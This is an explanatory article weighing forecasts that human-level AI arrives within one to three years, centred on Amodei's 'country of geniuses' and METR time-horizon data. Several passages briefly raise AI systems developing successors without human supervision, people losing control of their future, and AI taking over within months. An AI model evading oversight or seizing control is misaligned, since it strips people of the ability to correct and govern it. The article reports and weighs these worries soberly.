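# Forecasts of human-level AI within one to three years: the "country of geniuses in a data center" and how much weight to give it

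## What the "country of geniuses" forecast says

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, uses the phrase "a country of geniuses in a data center" to describe what he also calls "powerful AI". He means software that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone at a computer for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at once. In February 2026 he gave roughly even odds that it would arrive within one to three years.

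Researchers call a forecast of this kind an AI timeline. Amodei's has drawn attention partly because Anthropic has cited it to the White House and Congress as a reason to act. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wrote in a late 2025 critique that it knew of no other AI company with an official forecast for human-level AI. Amodei was fairly specific about what he meant by a "country of geniuses in a data center."

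### The definition of powerful AI

The phrase dates from October 2024, when Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, described how AI might improve health, poor economies, government and work. His subject was the five to ten years after such a system arrives, so he needed a starting line. He avoided "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for AI that does most or all intellectual work at least as well as people, because he found it imprecise and full of science-fiction baggage. He listed six properties instead:

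- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It could prove a theorem that has defeated mathematicians for decades, and it could also write an extremely good novel.
- It has every interface that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), asked about the job of his video editors. Amodei answered that the system would look at old interviews, read the reactions online, question Patel and his staff, and then do the editing.
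- It takes on jobs lasting hours, days or weeks and finishes them alone, asking when something is unclear. A firm might order new payroll software on Monday, answer two questions during the week, and have a tested program the week after.
- It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In a biology laboratory it would choose the experiment and then run the robot that handles the samples, or tell a technician what to do.
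- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At that rate, 40 hours of an expert's thinking and writing would take between 24 minutes and four hours, unless slow software or a slow experiment held it up.
- The copies can work separately or together. A hundred thousand of them might search for new antibiotics as one team while others each keep a different company's accounts.

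A system can have some of these properties and lack others. In late November 2026 the blogger thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem open since 1859. The same issue described AI systems as still remarkably bad at writing. By this account, AI can prove major theorems but can't yet write good novels. Amodei's test for whether a system has all the properties is informal. He told Patel that if the country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know it, and in February 2026 he was clear that it did not exist.

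Redwood Research tried to replace that test with something an observer could check. On its reading, powerful AI could carry on AI research with almost no human help. It could also do nearly all the remote scientific work at any one company or laboratory in most fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do from a computer. Redwood guessed that there would be enough copies to do more than a quarter of such work in the United States. It inferred these tests from Amodei's text and invited correction.

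### How a language model becomes an agent

Amodei expects powerful AI to look much like today's large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Developers train these models in two main stages.

The first is pretraining. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The program then shifts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Predicting very different texts well requires grammar, facts and some reasoning, and the weights come to encode all of these.

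Training on a wider range of text helped models generalize. Amodei recalled to Patel that OpenAI trained its early model GPT-1 on about a billion words of literary text, and its skill carried over poorly to other kinds of writing. GPT-2, which was trained on a wide range of internet text, could roughly continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, a simple statistical task that nobody had trained it to do.

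The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Some scores are objective, such as whether a mathematics answer matches the key or code passes its tests, while others depend on judgment, such as which of two replies a person finds more helpful. Amodei says each tenfold increase in training improves performance on a wide range of RL tasks by about the same amount. Patel pointed out that nobody has published a scaling law for RL comparable to the well-known ones for pretraining. Outsiders therefore have to take much of Amodei's claim on trust.

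An AI agent is such a model running in a loop, whereas a plain chatbot stops after each reply. Surrounding software carries out the model's commands, such as opening a file, running a program or clicking a button, and feeds each result back to the model, which then produces the next command. The loop continues until the task is finished or the agent reaches a set limit. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, edits files, runs the tests, and uses the error messages to try again. When Amodei writes about AI that works for weeks by itself, he is forecasting much better agents.

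### The dated statements

In the 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer, and he gave no probability. On March 6, 2025, Anthropic (2025) told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The submission set a slightly lower bar than Amodei's essay, because it required only "matching or exceeding" Nobel winners and its list of properties left out the millions of copies and their speed.

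On its website, Anthropic summarized the same submission in stronger words: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027." It credited this view to Amodei's essay, which had made a weaker claim. In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) went back to "could" when he testified to a House committee that powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". Redwood Research took "expect" to suggest a probability above 50% and "could" to suggest perhaps over 25%, and adopted about 50% as a working assumption for the company's view.

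By January 2026, Amodei was giving the forecast in years from the time of writing. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on January 26 according to Fortune (2026), Amodei (2026) wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, though it could also be "considerably further out". Later in the essay he gave it a "decent chance" of arriving in one to two years and a "very strong chance" in the next few. He also asked readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, as a thought experiment about national security rather than as a prediction.

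In the interview with Patel, Amodei put 90% on a country of geniuses within ten years, and later in the conversation 95% to 99%. He also had "a hunch", which he called "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, "maybe more like one to three". It is unclear which period he was giving even odds. Most recently, in June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, the regular gains from more computing power, held for "only a year or two longer".

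| Statement | Strength | In calendar dates |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | "could", no probability | 2026 at the earliest, no end date |
| Anthropic, submission, March 2025 | "could", no probability | late 2026 or 2027 at the earliest, no end date |
| Anthropic, website, March 2025 | "we expect" | about October 2026 to spring 2027 |
| Clark, June 2025 | "could be buildable" | by spring 2027 |
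| Amodei, January 2026 | "decent chance" | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| Amodei to Patel, February 2026 | about 50% | by February 2028 or February 2029 |
| Amodei to Patel, February 2026 | 90% or more | by February 2036 |
| Amodei, June 2026 | "likely", if scaling holds | June 2027 to June 2028 |

As of early December 2026, the year named in the original essay has a few weeks left. The end of the year won't refute the essay's forecast, because "as early as" sets no deadline. The website's "we expect" forecast will expire first. It runs through early 2027, which ends around March or April, though Redwood Research would wait until the start of July to call the prediction clearly false. The window given even odds in the interview ends in 2028 or 2029.

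If "we expect" meant at least 50%, the even-odds date also moved within eleven months, from early 2027 to early 2028 or early 2029. Amodei told Patel that his earlier hunch had been 2026, maybe 2027, and that he would not be surprised to be off by a year or two.

Since September 2026, Amodei's public statements have been more about the pace and control of AI than about when human-level AI will arrive. Perfil's *Dario Amodei es el CEO de Anthropic que desorienta a Wall Street* (2026) reports on his September 12 essay, in which he argued that the industry should slow down and set out a three-part plan for doing so. On November 25, according to Exame's *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente que os humanos* (2026), he denied wanting to hand political decisions to AI and warned against letting Claude develop its successors without effective human supervision. He gave no new date on either occasion.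 The kind of slowdown he wants would presumably push the date back, and his earlier forecasts did not explicitly allow for one.

### Why a timeline is a spread of probabilities

"One to three years" sounds like a delivery estimate. Amodei's numbers describe something looser, a set of probabilities laid across many possible years. Suppose the chance of arrival is the same every year. Even odds within three years then work out at about 21% a year, which gives the following chances that powerful AI exists by each date:

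| By February of | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2032 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 21% | 37% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

The last figure equals the 90% that Amodei gave for ten years. If the even odds apply to two years, the yearly chance is 29% and the ten-year figure is 97%, which falls within his other range of 95% to 99%. He did not present this arithmetic, and a constant yearly chance is a simplification. Still, on the three-year reading, his forecast implies a one-in-four chance that there will be no country of geniuses by February 2032.

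Amodei explained why the forecast might take more than ten years to come true. He assigned about five percentage points of probability to shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the factories making advanced chips, and another five to doubt about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars.

When a forecast spreads probability over several dates, a missed date also counts against it without refuting it. Suppose someone finds Redwood's 6% for early 2027 and a 50% forecast for the same date equally believable. If the date passes with no powerful AI, that person should then give the 50% view a weight of about 35% and Redwood's about 65%. Anyone who held the 50% view in late 2025 had to expect a good chance of arrival well before the deadline. Redwood estimated that this view implied a chance of more than 25% before October 2026. That period has passed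 without powerful AI, which already counts somewhat against the 50% view.

A forecaster who assumes a constant yearly chance could also reach February 2029 without the AI having arrived and say "even odds within three years" again without contradiction. But each year without arrival is some evidence that the yearly chance was lower, so the forecaster should reduce the 21% estimate.

### Other targets called AGI

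Much apparent disagreement about dates comes from people forecasting different things. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, from December 2026, notes that many chief executives have suggested AGI is already here. Whether they are right depends on the definition of AGI, and four definitions are common.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition does not require Nobel-level ability, but it may include physical work such as nursing, building and driving, depending on how one counts "most". A country of geniuses without enough robots could therefore fail to meet it.

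Katja Grace and colleagues run the largest surveys of AI researchers, which ask about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is far harder to reach than powerful AI because it covers every task and requires machines to be cheaper. Wording alone can also change the answer a lot. In the 2023 survey, the even-odds date was 2047 for machines doing every task and 2116 for machines able to take over every occupation, although the two conditions sound nearly the same.

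Metaculus, a forecasting website, needs questions it can settle, so it defines its "first general AI system" by a set of tests. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. It must also assemble a model car from instructions and reach set scores in answering questions and writing code. A system could pass all these tests and still be unable to run a research project for a week.

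Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" to mean an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. Minimal AGI would usually come before powerful AI, but not necessarily, because a system could surpass Nobel winners in most fields and still fail at some everyday task that any adult can do.

A hypothetical forecaster who thinks software is improving quickly and robots slowly might put even odds on minimal AGI by 2028, powerful AI by 2031, the Metaculus exam by 2032, OpenAI's AGI by 2036 and high-level machine intelligence by 2045. These dates are invented, but one consistent view can produce all five, and a journalist could present her as an optimist or a skeptic depending on which date they quoted.

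Amodei's dates also vary with what he is forecasting. In February 2026 he expected AI to handle software engineering from end to end in one or two years, barring a major shock, which he thought unlikely. He expected the country of geniuses in one to three years. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two after that, or possibly as long as five years after, though he doubted it would take that long. A month earlier he had written that AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years, and that it might become more capable than everyone in one to two.

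## The case for one to three years

Amodei bases his forecast on the theory that large models will keep improving with more computing power and more varied data, without any fundamentally new method. Other people with short timelines rely more on measurements, especially of how long a task AI agents can finish by themselves. That length has doubled every few months since 2023 and reached about two working days in early 2026.

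### The "big blob of compute"

Amodei told Patel that he has held the theory since 2017 and that he wrote it up as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued there that clever techniques matter very little, and he listed about seven things that do matter:

1. Raw computing power, or compute.
2. The quantity of data.
3. The quality and breadth of the data. A model trained only on novels would learn little about tax law.
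4. The length of training.
5. An objective that still works at enormous scale, such as predicting the next token in pretraining or reaching a goal in RL.
6. Normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a model in a workable range during training.
7. Conditioning, which helps training respond smoothly to small adjustments.

Companies can buy or build everything on this list. If the list is complete, a forecaster mainly needs to know how fast companies can add compute and data, and how far the models still have to go. Amodei judges that distance by comparing models with people. By his account, they advanced from the level of a smart high school student to a smart college student, then began to do PhD-level and professional work, and have gone further in coding. He said this happened within about a year or two of when he expected.

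But nobody has shown how many more tenfold increases in compute separate a model that does PhD-level work from one that outperforms Nobel Prize winners. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect powerful AI eventually, while the date comes from Amodei's sense of how close current models are to that level.

The theory also depends on RL improving with scale as pretraining did, because predicting text does not by itself teach a model to carry a week-long job through to the end. As evidence that RL does improve this way, Amodei pointed to other companies' published results, in which a model's score on mathematics contests rises linearly with the logarithm of training time. If a tenfold increase in RL training lifted a score from 40 to 55, for example, the next tenfold increase would lift it to about 70. Steady progress therefore takes exponentially more compute. Companies could supply it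 fairly cheaply while RL used a small share of their computers, but once that share is large, they have to build more data centers.

Patel raised an objection drawn from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of RL. A system that learned as people do would not need billions of dollars of data and custom-built practice environments to learn Excel. Amodei granted that there is a real puzzle, since models train on trillions of tokens, far more words than any person sees. He suggested that training falls somewhere between evolution and a lifetime of learning, because a human brain starts with structure that evolution supplied, whereas a model starts with random weights. Once trained, he said, a model learns quickly from the text it is given, up to about a million tokens.

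Patel then asked why companies still pay for environments that teach models to use Slack, the office messaging program. Amodei answered that nobody is trying to cover every skill. Developers started RL with mathematics contests, then moved to code, and are now adding many other tasks. He expects this variety to produce general ability, just as moving from GPT-1's narrow training set of fiction to a broad sample of the internet did for GPT-2.

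The precedent supports only part of Amodei's argument. When a model learns to predict internet text, its guesses can always be checked against the actual next word, but much professional work has no such automatic check. Skills learned through RL on tasks that a program can score would have to transfer to tasks that it can't. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic already sees substantial generalization of this kind, but he gave no figures.

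### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Since March 2025 it has published a chart of "time horizons". A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, counted in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR works it out as follows:

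1. It collects tasks, mostly in software, that a program can score. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the original mix. It ran from 66 snippets of a developer's work, lasting 1 to 30 seconds each, to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks. METR takes the average time of the successful attempts as a task's length, and estimates a length where nobody succeeded.
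3. An AI agent attempts each task, and METR records how often it succeeds.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve along which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the time horizon.
5. It plots each model's horizon against the model's release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height. A straight line on this chart means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

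In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes a task that involves writing software to match payments from different time zones and currencies without counting any twice. Experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average. An AI agent might take far less time, because the horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not the agent's speed.

The curve has the form p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, has a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success and 4 hours at 80%. Those two points give k = 1, so the model should complete about 94% of one-hour tasks and about 9% of tasks that take a person a working month.

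### The series and its upper limit

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates up to February 2026. The last row of the table comes from METR's tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
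| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon doubled about seven and a half times in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, or once every 4.7 months. The doubling time depends on the starting date. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it calculated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and 131 days since 2023. The doubling time since 2019 is about seven months.

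The newest estimates are also the least certain. METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. METR (2026) reported in February that human contractors had needed eight hours or less for most of the tasks behind the original estimates. By May it considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, so the "at least" in the last row marks a lower bound, with no upper bound given.

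On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models were getting better at work relevant to AI research and harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. There is no established trend line to extend for this kind of work.

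### Extending the line

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings, or 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 24 if it doubles every seven.

Benjamin Todd, founder of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, offers a more recent starting point. He used Anthropic's internal index of model ability to estimate that the best available models can handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The writer Ramez Naam reported the estimate in November in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Todd inferred it from other test scores, and METR did not measure it directly.

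| Starting point | Target | Doublings | If doubling takes 4 months | If doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, March 2026 | working month | 3.4 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| 16 hours, March 2026 | working year | 7.0 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| 35 hours, November 2026 | working month | 2.3 | August 2027 | March 2028 |
| 35 hours, November 2026 | working year | 5.8 | October 2028 | April 2030 |

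Amodei's definition requires AI that can work alone for days or weeks. Every projected date for month-long tasks falls within his window, which closes in February 2029. Year-long tasks fall within it only at the faster pace. The two starting points, 16 hours and then 35 hours eight months later, imply a doubling time of about seven months. Neither number is firm enough to show a slowdown, but they don't support the four-month pace either.

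The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant, that success half the time is good enough, and that METR's tasks resemble real work. Even if all three assumptions hold, the calculation covers only one part of what Amodei means by powerful AI, because an agent that can complete a month of programming might still be unable to write a good novel.

### Others who expect it soon

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a target it restated in a September 2026 post on research acceleration. The company gave no probability of meeting this goal, which covers only AI research. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an Amazon conference in December that he expects progress to speed up again in 2027, but he gave no date for human-level AI (Business Standard, 2026).

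Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gives a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. Minimal AGI is usually a lower bar than Amodei's "powerful AI", so Legg's forecast could be right even if Amodei's is wrong.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecast forward by five months in November. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports that the group now expects a superhuman AI researcher by 2027 and sees a 35% to 65% chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028. The second target is close to Redwood Research's reading of powerful AI, and the range includes Amodei's even odds on the shorter, two-year reading of his forecast. Eli Lifland, one of the group's founders, wrote that he was very worried people might lose control of their future within three to 12 months.

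The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the group's direction but doesn't quite endorse its dates. He gives a somewhat under 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher", which he defines as a system that can fully automate AI research, will arrive in 2027. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause.

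These forecasts are less independent than they look. The AI Futures Project said its biggest new evidence was a single METR study, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping to build them. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. Thezvi complained that people were treating this as news when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same thing for months. When several forecasters change their estimates after the same report, that should count as roughly one piece of evidence. Amodei has presumably been looking at Anthropic's internal data all along.

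### Success half the time

Critics of METR's chart object that a 50% bar makes AI look more capable than it is, since an employee who failed at half of all assignments would not last long. At 80% success, Claude Mythos Preview's horizon drops from 16 hours to 4. From there, AI would reach month-long tasks in January 2028 if the horizon doubles every four months, or in May 2029 if it doubles every seven. Those dates are eight and 14 months later than at 50%. Higher bars shorten the horizon much further. The formula above puts it at about ten minutes for 99% success, although a curve fitted to a few hundred tasks is least reliable at its ends.

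The 50% success threshold matters less when someone can check the result. If a test can identify a correct program, a company can run the agent five times and keep a version that passes. With a 50% chance each time, at least one attempt would succeed 97% of the time if failures were independent. They usually aren't, because the same model tends to repeat its mistakes, but repetition still helps. It doesn't help with a legal strategy or a choice of research direction, where most of the difficulty is in recognizing a good attempt. The 50% threshold is therefore a weak objection to forecasts about programming but a much stronger one to forecasts of a country of geniuses.

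### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. *Against the METR graph*, by Nathan Witkin, quotes METR's list of differences. A program has to be able to score every task, which leaves little room for value judgments. The agent never has to deal with other agents, rarely has to economize on a limited resource, and seldom faces serious consequences for a mistake. In an office, the assignment may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

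AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own work, and these are far lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

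Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. By his account, estimates based on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist in the particular field could, by METR's own estimate, be up to ten times faster. That could account for much of a 33-fold gap, but not all of it.

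If the gap stays at 33 times, or about five doublings, it delays the forecast by about 20 months at the faster pace but doesn't overturn it. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Results at lower success rates are more favorable to Amodei's forecast. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the horizon at that success rate at least doubled in seven months.

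OpenAI's October figures suggest a 50% horizon of around two and a half hours. Month-long tasks are about six doublings beyond that, which means October 2028 if the horizon doubles every four months and April 2030 if it doubles every seven. This is probably the fairest version of the extrapolation, since it starts from the kind of work people want AI to do. It puts month-long research tasks near the end of Amodei's window or a year beyond it.

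### Whether the trend will hold

The past trend is fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves are less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would shift the forecast dates by about five months at the faster pace. The reanalysis did not test whether METR used stronger programmers to time its harder tasks. If METR did, those tasks look shorter than they should, and AI has been improving faster than the chart shows.

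In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian found a distortion in the other direction. He re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without METR's assumption that each doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI, so a model could go from three minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models crossed that easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so part of the rapid growth in those years came from the scale. Beyond 30 minutes METR's assumption holds up well, which is reassuring for an extrapolation that starts at 16 hours.

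The next few doublings may not keep the same pace. Suppose the first takes four months and each one after it takes a month longer than the last, because compute becomes harder to add. AI would then reach month-long tasks 18 months after the 16-hour mark instead of 14, and year-long tasks after 49 months instead of 28. If AI instead helps to build its successors and each doubling takes half a month less than the one before, those times would fall to 11 and 17 months. Either change moves the date for month-long tasks by only three or four months, but it moves the date for year-long tasks by 11 months or more.

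## The case for the 2030s

Many people who think today's methods lead to human-level AI still expect it in the 2030s. They think current models can't learn on the job or work reliably for weeks, as a good employee can, and that extra computing power will soon produce less progress. Two of the best-known people with this view have moved their dates forward since October.

### Where the forecasters stand now

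Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that AGI was five to ten years away. By about the end of May he was saying 2030, give or take a year. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) sets the two statements side by side. In October he shortened his estimate again to two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029 according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

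His range now overlaps Amodei's, although his bar is in some ways higher. Hassabis wants a system with every human cognitive ability, including the creativity of the greatest scientists. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes his proposed test, in which developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In April, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he still listed continual learning, long-term planning, better memory and greater consistency as missing. Researchers would have to supply all four by 2029 to meet his current date.

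Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Amodei, has moved further. In June 2025 he called continual learning a huge bottleneck in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025). He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In November 2026 he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

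Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked on self-driving cars at Tesla, said in October 2025 that AGI was a decade away. *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025) quotes the standard he had in mind, an agent that works like an employee or an intern. A year later Karpathy wrote that the best AI could finish in weeks some work that had taken experienced professionals years, but that most professionals "still see only a modest uplift" (Business Today, *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*). A decade is still the most recent forecast widely attributed to him, but it is hard to reconcile with his newer comments.

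Other forecasters still have medians between 2034 and 2040. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, gives a median of 2038 in *Broad Timelines*, with a 10% chance of arrival within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. He argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to hold a narrow forecast. The blogger Scott Alexander gives 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 in *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a median of 2040 from Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil's earlier median, for the somewhat easier target of automating all remote work, was 2045.

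| Forecaster | What the forecast is for | Latest estimate | Given in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | every human cognitive ability | 2028 or 2029 | October 2026 |
| Patel | best-expert level in every field | by 2030 | November 2026 |
| Alexander | able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | median 2034 | June 2026 |
| Karpathy | AGI | about 2035 | October 2025 |
| Ord | able to take over the world, and doubling the pace of science | median 2038 | 2026 |
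| Erdil | full automation | median 2040 | November 2026 |

### The video editor after six months

Patel argued from his experience employing video editors. Over many months they learn what he and his audience like and which trade-offs to make, so an editor is worth far more to him after six months than in the first week.

Patel has tried to hand parts of this work to AI. He wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) site that by June 2025 he had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his production work. He told Amodei that models did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of picking the best clips from a transcript. A new hire might do no better, but Patel could coach the new hire and had no comparable way to help the model improve, so he kept hiring people.

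The trouble is that a model's weights are set in training and normally stay fixed after release. If Patel tells the model that he likes shorter pauses, the correction goes into its context window, the text it can take in at one time. The next session starts without it. He can save notes and load them again, but notes capture only what somebody has put into words, and an experienced editor would struggle to write down everything they had learned in six months.

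Companies buy practice environments for RL to train models in office skills. In *Thoughts on AI progress*, Patel (2025) also argued that they would have little reason to do this if a model that learned like a person were close. This is suggestive at best, because a company might want revenue now from a model that can use Excel, whatever it expects in two years.

Patel also thought that solving the problem would change things very quickly. Copies of one model could work as accountants, programmers and researchers at once and pool what they learned. TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025) summarizes his view that such a system would in effect be a superintelligence. He expected some diminishing returns. In an essay that a reader quotes on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he wrote that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal and the next thousand would learn less.

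### Amodei's three replies

Replying to Patel in February 2026, Amodei said that models may not need to learn on the job. He argued that broad training gives them wider knowledge than any person has. They can also read a context of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, which he said would take him days or weeks. He described learning within the context as a little weaker and shorter-term than human learning at work. Still, he thought broad training and learning in context together might be enough for the country of geniuses, and would at least get a large part of the way.

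Six months at work is about 1,000 hours. Someone who read or heard 150 words a minute throughout would take in about nine million words, or 12 million tokens, not counting video. That is 12 times Amodei's million-token context. Patel guessed 10 million to 100 million tokens.

Contexts of that length take a lot of compute because, in the standard design, the model relates each token to every earlier one. A context ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Patel argued in 2025 that going from two million tokens to a billion would be implausible without a new design. Amodei told Patel that long contexts were an engineering problem. Servers have to keep many intermediate results in memory, and a model trained on short contexts may get worse on long ones, so developers have to train it on long ones too. Patel pointed out that context windows had grown from about 2,000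 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023, and had stayed in roughly the same range since.

The evidence from 2026 favors Patel so far. Tom's Guide wrote in October that AI assistants could still lose track of important information in long conversations, even with large context windows. In late November Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the hardest in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor". This is one person's judgment about one job, though it is the job he had asked Amodei about nine months earlier.

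Amodei next cited programming, saying that users of Claude Code rarely complained that the model hadn't worked at their company for a year. Patel suggested that programming was a special case, because the codebase serves as a memory outside the model. Amodei used this point to support his own view. He said a new engineer might need six months to understand a codebase, whereas a model gets what it needs by reading the codebase into its context.

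The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is the best evidence from 2026 for this reply. thezvi reports that the first version was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and that Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. The longer version is many times larger than a million-token context, so most of it must have been stored in files during the work. AI can evidently carry out a very large project when the files contain everything that matters.

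In most jobs, the files don't contain everything a worker needs to know. Even in software, specialists can work much faster than the generally skilled programmers METR timed, presumably because some of what they know isn't written down. Amodei suggested that an AI editor could study the history of Patel's edits, but that history shows which cuts the editors made and seldom the reasons for them. An employer could record more, such as rejected drafts and the conversations about them. How far Amodei's reply extends beyond programming depends on how much of a job people have written down.

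Amodei also saw a good chance that researchers would solve continual learning itself within a year or two, by February 2028 at the latest. In August, Patel (2026) was already considering the consequences in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, such as safety rules that no longer fit because they assume a model is finished before its release. But in November he still said that current models lacked basic learning abilities. Ten of Amodei's 24 months have passed.

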